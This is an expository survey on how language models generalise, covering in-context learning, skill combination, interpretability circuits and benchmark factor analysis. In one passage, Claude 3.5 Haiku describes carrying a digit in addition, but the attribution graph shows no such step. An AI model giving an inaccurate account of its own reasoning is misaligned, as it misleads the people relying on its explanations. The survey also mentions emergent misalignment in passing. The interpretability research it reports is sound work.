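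Models can handle larger gaps in their training tasks when the tasks have the right structure. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the training tasks come from several groups, each a low-dimensional subspace in which the coefficients vary in only a few ways. The models first learned what the groups had in common, then quickly learned the differences. They could also do tasks from regions that had no chance of appearing in training.

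Generalisation can also be temporary. In Raventós and colleagues' small models, when the number of training tasks, M, was below the threshold, predictions first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. The time to the turning point grew roughly as M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks about doubled it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces this pattern in a model simple enough to analyse. In that model, error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes an intermediate state in which a model memorises only some of its training tasks. It also hypothesises that above a certain diversity a model would never switch to memorising, however long it trained.

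These results are hard to apply to language because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, there is no agreed way to divide text into tasks and count them. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) proposes counting categories that linguists already use. *Facts in Stats* (2025) uses artificial sequences that are closer to text, with facts placed inside templates. Small transformers had to recall facts in templates that had never contained them during training. Greater diversity helped only when training was long enough, and after short training an intermediate amount worked best.

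### Combining skills that never appeared together

Reading ordinary text requires combining many skills, such as following a metaphor or working out what a pronoun refers to. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that a model which keeps getting better at prediction must learn to combine skills in ways its training text never did. They start with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators a probability of one half each has a loss of 0.69 on a question about who feared violence, while a person's loss would be zero.

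Arora and Goyal call this avoidable part of the loss *excess entropy*. The rest is unavoidable, because a writer could have continued in many ways. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Each short piece of text draws on several skills, chosen at random from a long list.

2. A model's rate of error on comprehension questions rises and falls with its excess entropy.

3. According to measured scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the model and its training data, increasing both tenfold roughly halves the excess entropy.

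4. Because the skills are mixed at random, the remaining errors cannot be concentrated on most of the combinations. Competence at combinations therefore improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Roughly speaking, a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence.

There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose 5 skills from 1,000. Even if each of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens had been a separate document showing a different combination, the documents would have covered less than 4% of the combinations. A model trained on that much data that is competent at 10% of the combinations must therefore have learned some of them without seeing an example.

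This count works only for short texts. A long document that uses 50 skills contains over two million combinations of five, so a few million such documents could in principle include every possible combination. The theory also assumes scaling laws instead of deriving them, and it assumes that writers choose skills at random, whereas in real text legal argument appears with footnotes far more often than with slapstick. Arora and Goyal conclude that a model must combine skills if their assumptions hold, but they do not explain how it does so.

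Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) based a test, *Skill-Mix*, on this argument. They collected 101 skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 uncommon topics such as sewing and duelling. For each question, the model is given a random topic and k random skills, and must write a few sentences about the topic that use all of the skills. In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. Its duellist called his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and blamed any possible defeat on uneven ground. The researchers themselves took over seven minutes on average to answer questions with four skills.

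Yu, Kaur and colleagues found that most of the chat models they tested struggled to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Choosing five of 101 skills and one of 100 topics gives about 7.9 billion versions of the five-skill test. Using estimates of how often each skill and topic occurs on the web, they calculated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used combinations of skills and topic absent from its training text. For six skills, they put the share above half.

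The researchers could not search GPT-4's training data, so the novelty is an estimate. Language models graded the answers, and people checked a sample. When the researchers removed 17 skills that are common on the web, most models did much worse, which suggests that familiarity still mattered. But the test makes it unlikely that recall explains all of GPT-4's successes. It demonstrates new combinations of skills that the training covered one by one.

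### Training on brackets and grids before language

If training first on data that contains no language helps a model learn language, coverage cannot explain the improvement. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with a billion weights on strings of 128 types of brackets, in which every opening bracket must eventually close, and then on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The model's final loss was about 0.6% lower than without the bracket training.

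*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of grids, each 12 by 12 cells. Each cell has one of ten states and changes at every step according to its neighbours. The rule for these changes is a small neural network with random weights, which differ for every sequence. A model must therefore work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. This is a form of in-context learning with an enormous number of training tasks, since each rule is a different task.

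Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids before ordinary text. This lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 4 to 6% in their larger models, and the models needed less text to reach a given perplexity. Starting with the grids worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of other natural text. Gains on reasoning tests varied. On school mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report larger savings with other algorithmic data, where their models reached the same loss with 55% of the usual amount of natural-language text.

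In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) question how much of this benefit remains with a better baseline. They reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a 5.4% improvement from grid training. Then they changed the range of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. That change alone improved the model without grid training by 9.0%, and the models with and without grid training became indistinguishable. When total computing power was fixed, replacing some of the language training with synthetic data never lowered the loss on language, even when the alternative was to repeat the same text. Adding brackets and grids to the language training helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens.

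Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found a more lasting effect on benchmarks. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights, some on as many as 100 billion tokens. A short initial phase of training on brackets raised the average score on ten tests by about 1.3 points for models with 3 billion weights and 0.6 points for those with 7 billion. An equally short phase on ordinary text had almost no effect.

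The ability to find a particular earlier item plausibly transfers from these tasks to language. Bracket training did not reliably improve judgements of grammar, but it made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. Matching a closing bracket to its opening one requires finding a particular earlier item, and so does copying a cell's neighbours from the previous grid. Removing duplicates from a list, another synthetic task, only requires keeping track of which items have already occurred. Starting with this task lowered the average by 7.2 points.

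Stern and colleagues mainly compared loss, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compared test scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues also did not vary the starting values that had made such a difference, and they ran most configurations only once. A small amount of transfer from non-linguistic data seems likely, especially when text is scarce, but a gain of about one point is far too small to explain the breadth of a large language model.

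### A model of orbits without a law of gravity

Small models can also predict very well and fail on a closely related question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems it had not trained on.

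Newton's law can produce these orbits from the masses and distances of the bodies. To test whether the model had learned anything like that law, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, velocities and relative positions directly.

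Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model can predict a planet's orbit without calculating a force. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned such a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. Training a model to predict moves rewards it only for tracking as much of the board as the prediction requires. Similarly, a planet's next position follows from the shape of its ellipse, so the model can predict it by continuing the curve.

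In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model began with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined its internal values and found only a rough map of space. A transformer learned to fit ellipses when they used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force.

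Transformers can therefore learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits, though Liu and colleagues used simpler systems with one planet each. The restriction they placed on the model also gave it a hint, because in Newton's theory the next position depends only on the current state. Either method could produce accurate predictions, so accuracy alone didn't show which one a model used.

### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

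In the 15 puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small GPT-style model on a million solutions, each written as a random starting board followed by a solving program's moves. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 it made exactly the same moves as the program. There are over ten trillion possible boards, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

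Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same on a board that was already solved, and it assigned its first mistakes a probability of over 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably include very few or none. Every training solution passed through a board one move from the end, but almost always after a long series of moves rather than at the start. The model had evidently not learned to treat these two cases alike. Cao and Vempala's theorem allows this kind of failure on very rare prompts. The puzzle also shows that a large number of training examples can still leave parts of the space uncovered. Adding some nearly solved boards to the training data would be the obvious remedy.

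### What carries over to large models

The regression experiments show that a transformer can learn a general method from a finite set of tasks, even when memorising them would give a lower loss. A large model's success on a task therefore doesn't imply that the task was in its training data. But the experiments don't show for which abilities a large model has had enough different training tasks to learn a general method. It may have had far more than enough for translation and far too few for some obscure kind of puzzle, and its greater capacity to memorise could raise the number it needs.

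Like BERT on HANS, the orbit and puzzle models failed on questions unlike those in their training, but a large language model won't necessarily fail at the same problems. Its training text includes physics textbooks and descriptions of simple puzzles, and Vafa and colleagues' model was roughly ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* notes that the researchers also gave orbital data to three large models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predicted the orbits well but produced strange force laws. Those models had surely encountered Newton's law in their training text, but they failed to apply it to the numbers in the prompt. Newer models may well do better, though a correct answer wouldn't show whether they had inferred the law from the orbits or recalled it from a textbook.

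## Looking inside models for machinery that tasks share

To find out whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out, researchers can trace the answer to the training documents that made it likely, or follow the computation that produced it. Both approaches also help show whether a model's weights hold many separate skills or fewer parts that many tasks share. Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code changed a model's answers to unrelated questions, suggested that tasks share some parts but did not identify them.

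### Documents that give an answer and documents that show a method

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much individual pretraining documents affected the answers of two models from the company Cohere. The models have 7 and 35 billion weights and were trained on the same data.

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so the researchers used *influence functions*, which estimate the outcome from the trained model:

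influence = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

L is the model's loss on the document, and f is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer. The gradients ∇L and ∇f describe how L and f would change if each weight increased slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks a document's effect in directions where changing the weights would sharply raise that loss.

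A document has positive influence if learning it also makes the answer more likely. Suppose an invented model has one weight, and raising it lowers the loss on the document (∇L = −3) and makes the answer more likely (∇f = 2). If H is 4, the influence is 1.5. If raising the weight made the answer less likely instead (∇f = −2), the influence would be −1.5.

Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, against 80 questions for each model. Half the questions were factual, such as how high the tallest mountain is. The other half required a calculation: two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope between two points for both.

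They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the calculations, they found an answer only twice for the smaller model, both times by combining separate documents, and never for the larger. When they searched part of the whole collection, though, they found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

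The documents that most influenced calculations tended to show a method. For the slope questions, documents that gave the procedure in code or as an equation appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Similar formatting explained some of this pattern but probably not most of it, because the pattern was mostly absent from control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning.

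The study is good evidence that a model can learn a method from worked examples and apply it to new numbers, as the small transformers did with linear regression. It gives little evidence of transfer between types of calculation, because a document's influence on one type usually did not predict its influence on another. Code may be an exception, since it was unusually influential for all three types.

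The documents were a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the influential documents were clearly relevant and the sample contained many partial answers that had little influence. The scores are also approximate, because the researchers had to estimate the Hessian, treated the network's layers as independent and left out the weights that control attention. They also ignored the effects of fine-tuning, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers.

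In one check, the researchers removed the highest-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a 7-billion-weight model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random, which supports the method. But they chose simple calculations that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and harder reasoning may depend on training data in other ways.

### Features and attribution graphs

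Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. *Attention heads* move information from one token's position to another, and *MLP blocks* process the information at each position using units called neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024. The substitute is made of *features*, units that are inactive on most text and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers trained the features to reproduce the MLP blocks' output with as few active at once as possible. Their largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

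An *attribution graph* shows how the active features produce the next token for one prompt. The strength of an arrow between two features is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to the later one. The researchers remove the weakest parts of the graph and group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about the real one. They test it by suppressing or adding features in the real model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

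In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model evidently used the same step to find both capitals.

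### One concept in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had much the same structure. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and helped select the right word. The groups that the languages shared contained 27 features, 20 of which were active in all three prompts.

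The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time.

| Features replaced | Replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small | Hot, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

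Features taken from English worked in French and Chinese, which is strong evidence that the three languages shared this machinery. But the synonym features had to be six times as active as in an ordinary prompt, so the experiment pushed the model well outside its normal state. The graphs also do not explain attention, which appears to carry an important link from "opposite" to "large".

To test the idea more widely, the researchers compared the features active in paragraphs on many topics with those active in translations of the same paragraphs. In the middle layers, translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did, and the overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. The first and last layers were much more specific to each language. The shared features also connected more strongly to English words than to their equivalents in other languages.

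Shared features of this kind could let a model learn tax law from English documents and explain it in Portuguese. But Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* that large models sometimes invent an answer when asked in one language about a fact their training text gave in another. To find out why, they trained transformers with about 2 million weights on facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages.

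Every model learned to recall facts almost perfectly in the language it had seen them in. When the models were asked in the other language, their accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. The models that did well in the other language had developed similar internal representations of a fact in both languages early in training, and a measure of this similarity correlated with cross-language accuracy at above 0.95. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, so a single model can share some kinds of fact between languages and not others.

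Models were more likely to form separate representations when the language helped to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, and when the languages were easy to tell apart. Stating more of the facts in both languages encouraged shared ones. These models are tiny, so the figures do not indicate how often large models fail, but they show how a model can learn two languages well and still store a fact in only one.

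### An addition feature in a list of citations

For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a last digit of 5. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this in the graph.

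The same feature was active in text that contained no written sum. In a list of academic citations, it was active when the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active when a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, ending at minute 45.

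The researchers tested the citation example by replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the feature to add. This is one of the clearest cases of a model using the same part in very different settings. Researchers do not know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

Most prompts also activated several mechanisms at once. In the Dallas example, a shortcut to "Austin" operated alongside the two-step route through Texas. When the model had to name Michael Jordan's sport, both features for Jordan and a more general path from the word "sport" supported "basketball". A model can recall an answer and work it out at the same time, so evidence of a general method doesn't rule out memorisation.

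### Attention heads that several tasks use

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a smaller version of GPT-2. In one, Matthew and Robert are at a school, Robert gives someone a ring, and the model has to name the recipient. In the other, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour.

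The researchers looked for each task's *circuit*, the set of parts that produces the answer. They replaced a head's activity with its activity on a different prompt and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. Some heads detected a repeated word, such as "Robert" or "pencil", and others copied a word from the prompt into the answer. A further group of heads directed the copying away from "Robert" in the naming task, while a different group directed it towards the pencil's colour in the colour task.

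GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the naming circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the naming circuit. This is better evidence of a shared procedure than the 78% overlap, because tasks can use the same heads for different purposes.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how much can be concluded from overlap between tasks' circuits. They identified circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. Disabling the heads and MLP blocks in a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those in another task's circuit. Many of the shared parts seem to be needed for almost any task, which could also be one reason scores on different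 benchmarks rise together.

Studying individual neurons gave the opposite result. Disabling a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's, but few neurons were important across many examples of the same task. Results also depended on the method used to estimate importance. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by an average of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Researchers who report that two tasks share machinery therefore need to specify the size of the parts and the method used to find them, and ideally to show that changing a part has the same effect in both tasks.

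*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports more selective sharing. On average, 73% of a task's "lexical task heads" were the same under two styles of prompt. Related tasks also had many heads in common, while unrelated tasks often used different heads.

### Changing the task without changing the prompt

A *task vector* is a pattern of internal activity that makes a model perform a particular task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, used one to study what shared heads do. Their prompts stated which of three possible arrows were present in a diagram and asked about one of them. The researchers averaged a model's early internal activity on prompts that asked about the first arrow, did the same for the second arrow, and subtracted one average from the other.

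Adding the difference to the model's activity made Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B report on the second arrow even though the prompt still asked about the first. The same attention heads then responded more to the second arrow, and their effects on later heads changed. Predicting a later head's response from measurements on the model's current task, rather than from an average over both tasks, reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen.

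This suggests how a model could use a limited set of parts for many tasks, with the prompt setting an internal state that determines what each part does. But the two tasks were very similar, so a model may not be able to switch between tasks as different as translation and arithmetic in the same way.

### Sums in digits, words and code

Arithmetic lets researchers vary the form of a problem while keeping the calculation the same. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models the same 2,000 problems in four formats. For each model, they identified the 1% of MLP units that mattered most in each format and measured how much each set overlapped with the set for the digit format.

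| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | – |
| English words | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models with more overlap between the units they used for digits and for English words were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and was not statistically significant for Italian. When a model barely used its digit units on a problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. Using them made a correct answer more likely but far from certain. De Varda and colleagues also altered the activity of these units directly, and the results supported a causal role, though they have no theory of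 why overlap predicts success.

The low scores also show that a model can add well in digits but often fail to use that ability when the same sum is written in words, much as BERT failed to use word order in the HANS pairs. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that models used the same small core of neurons for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, while less important neurons were more specific to each format.

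Arithmetic and grammar seem to share much less. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits in five models with up to 8 billion weights. The circuits for sums written in digits resembled those for sums written in English words. Writing out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, without calculating it, used a noticeably different circuit, so the type of task mattered more than the symbols in the prompt. The circuits for grammar tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", had little in common with those for arithmetic.

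The researchers also tried two tasks that depend on how smaller parts fit into larger ones. The model had to identify which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, or find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. To test whether one circuit could do both tasks, they ran the model on one task with only the other task's circuit left intact, and replaced the activity in the rest of the model with activity from a prompt that had a different answer. Neither circuit could do the other task. The researchers may have missed some sharing, because they used one of the methods that Li and Subramani found to disagree and mainly examined the first token of each answer. But they got similar results with larger circuits, and the failed swap is stronger evidence against sharing than a low overlap score.

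Together, these studies suggest that models reuse parts mainly when tasks require the same operation, such as adding digits or copying a word. Such reuse can extend a model's abilities to many new settings, but it does not imply that practice at arithmetic will improve grammar, or that a model uses one general procedure for everything it does.

### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. Even in those cases, a graph captures only a small part of what the model does. The examples show that shared machinery exists, but not how common it is.

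In Haiku, the features reconstructed the MLP blocks' output with an average normalised error of 21.7%. The graphs take the model's attention as given, so this figure does not measure how much of the whole computation is unexplained. For instance, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it chooses option B because B is marked internally as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

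Ameisen and colleagues also tested a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. The researchers can correct the substitute's errors for a particular prompt, but the corrected version may still work differently inside. When they changed the activity of features, the effects one layer later were similar in the corrected version and the original, but they increasingly diverged in later layers.

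The method can also miss machinery that tasks share. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completed with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger substitutes tend to split a general concept into more specialised features, so two tasks can appear to use different parts when the model itself uses the same part for both.

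## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

If many tasks use the same parts of a model, a model that is better than others at one task should usually be better at the rest too. Researchers can check this without looking inside any model, by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and calculating whether models that do well on one also do well on another.

A long list of passed tests shows the range of a model's abilities, but a developer could produce the same list by training for each test separately. Scores on different tests that rise together across many models suggest a common cause, although the cause could be how companies build models rather than an ability the tasks share.

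### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this.

Researchers usually measure such a pattern with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across people or models. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variation shows how well a single number could stand in for all the scores. The share is typically 40 to 60% for human test batteries, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

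Suppose there are k tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation r. The total variance is k. The first component weights the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r, so

share of first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A high share means less when it comes from only a few tests. Three tests with correlations of 0.8 give a share of 2.6/3, or 87%, while twelve tests with the same correlations give 82%. Three tests with no correlation still give 33%.

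*Factor analysis* is a related method that first sets aside the variation specific to each test. Researchers often report the percentage of the *common* variance (the variance shared among tests) that a factor explains. This percentage depends on how many factors they extract, and with only one factor it is 100% by definition, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

Neither method identifies a cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can arise without any general ability if each test draws on many small elements and the tests share some of them. If two tests each depend equally on 100 independent elements and share 80 of them, their scores will correlate at 0.8. Other psychologists have suggested that separate abilities help one another to develop. In both accounts, *g* is a summary of test scores but not a single thing in the mind.

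### The first studies of language models

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two early attempts to find such factors in language models. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They extracted three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models. The three factors were also correlated with one another, so a more general factor could still underlie all three.

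In 2024 Ilić and Gignac started with the 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Removing near-duplicates left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had hoped to find separate factors matching a theory of human abilities, such as reasoning about new problems and subject knowledge, but no statistical model with those factors fitted the data acceptably. They concluded that the general factor was better described as achievement than intelligence.

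Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares how benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a test makes little difference. However, some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common. The range of models also affects the correlation. Almost any two benchmarks that cover models from 2019 to 2025 will rank them similarly, because the newest models beat the oldest ones at nearly everything.

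### One number for every model, and what it leaves out

These correlations are the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single overall score. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score on that benchmark. It estimates the difficulty and steepness of each curve from the results of models that took several of the same tests. An old, easy benchmark can then help place early models on the same scale as the latest ones, even if no single test suits both.

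Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. It also calculates separate scores for some subjects. A model with a general index of 155 could score 160 in mathematics, which means it does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

A single number for each model fits the benchmark scores well but not perfectly. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures about half the variance in scores. A second, much smaller component is borderline statistically significant. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of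 Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

This second component matches Anthropic's apparent focus at the time on programming and on models that act for the user. The extra effort on those tasks evidently did not make Claude equally exceptional at mathematics. The evidence is thin, though, because the component is barely distinguishable from noise and the analysis relied on estimates for many missing scores.

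### Removing the effect of size

A strong general factor makes it harder to show that a benchmark measures a particular ability. The extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure is called its *construct validity*. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with scores on a history test. Otherwise, the scores are not evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from general success at benchmarks.

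Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a measure of model size. He used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set that includes detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and evaluating logical formulas. For each task, he fitted a curve that predicted a model's score from its number of weights. He then recalculated the correlations using only the differences between actual and predicted scores.

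The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the correlations were equal, the formula above would put the first component's share at about 66% before the adjustment and 51% after. Size therefore leaves a substantial part of the pattern unexplained. The tasks also share a multiple-choice format, which may contribute to the remaining correlation.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion caused by ignoring size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In a model where size affects each ability directly and scores follow an S-shaped curve, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, in a version with the curve and no information about size, so the curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

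His model also predicted scores on withheld tasks somewhat better than a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drop in correlations is the stronger evidence that size matters.

### The frontier models of July 2026

Companies no longer publish the sizes of most leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date rather than model size. He used a snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models under the same conditions. The snapshot had 421 model configurations with enough scores on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main results depend on the only 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before he collected the data.

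Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used *parallel analysis*, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than expected from random data of the same shape. Only one factor met this test. When he extracted three factors anyway to compare them, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

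Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that first factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the factor's share fell 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. This was just short of his 15-point threshold, and he reported it as a miss. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When the data had one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

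Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid work or the use of tools in a job. Zhu asked whether they measure something the others do not, and two tests led to different conclusions.

The first test was for a separate economic factor. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment for date, so there was no separate economic factor by the rule he had set in advance. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks were most strongly related to the same factor. But that factor is not a clear measure of economic ability, because a hard programming test and a test of broad knowledge were related to it more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks were.

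The second test measured how well a model's results on the other eleven benchmarks predicted each economic score. The table shows how much of the variation in those scores each kind of information explained, averaged over the four economic benchmarks.

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other scores | 77% |
| Three factors from the other scores | 81% |
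| Three factors and other facts about the model | 80% |

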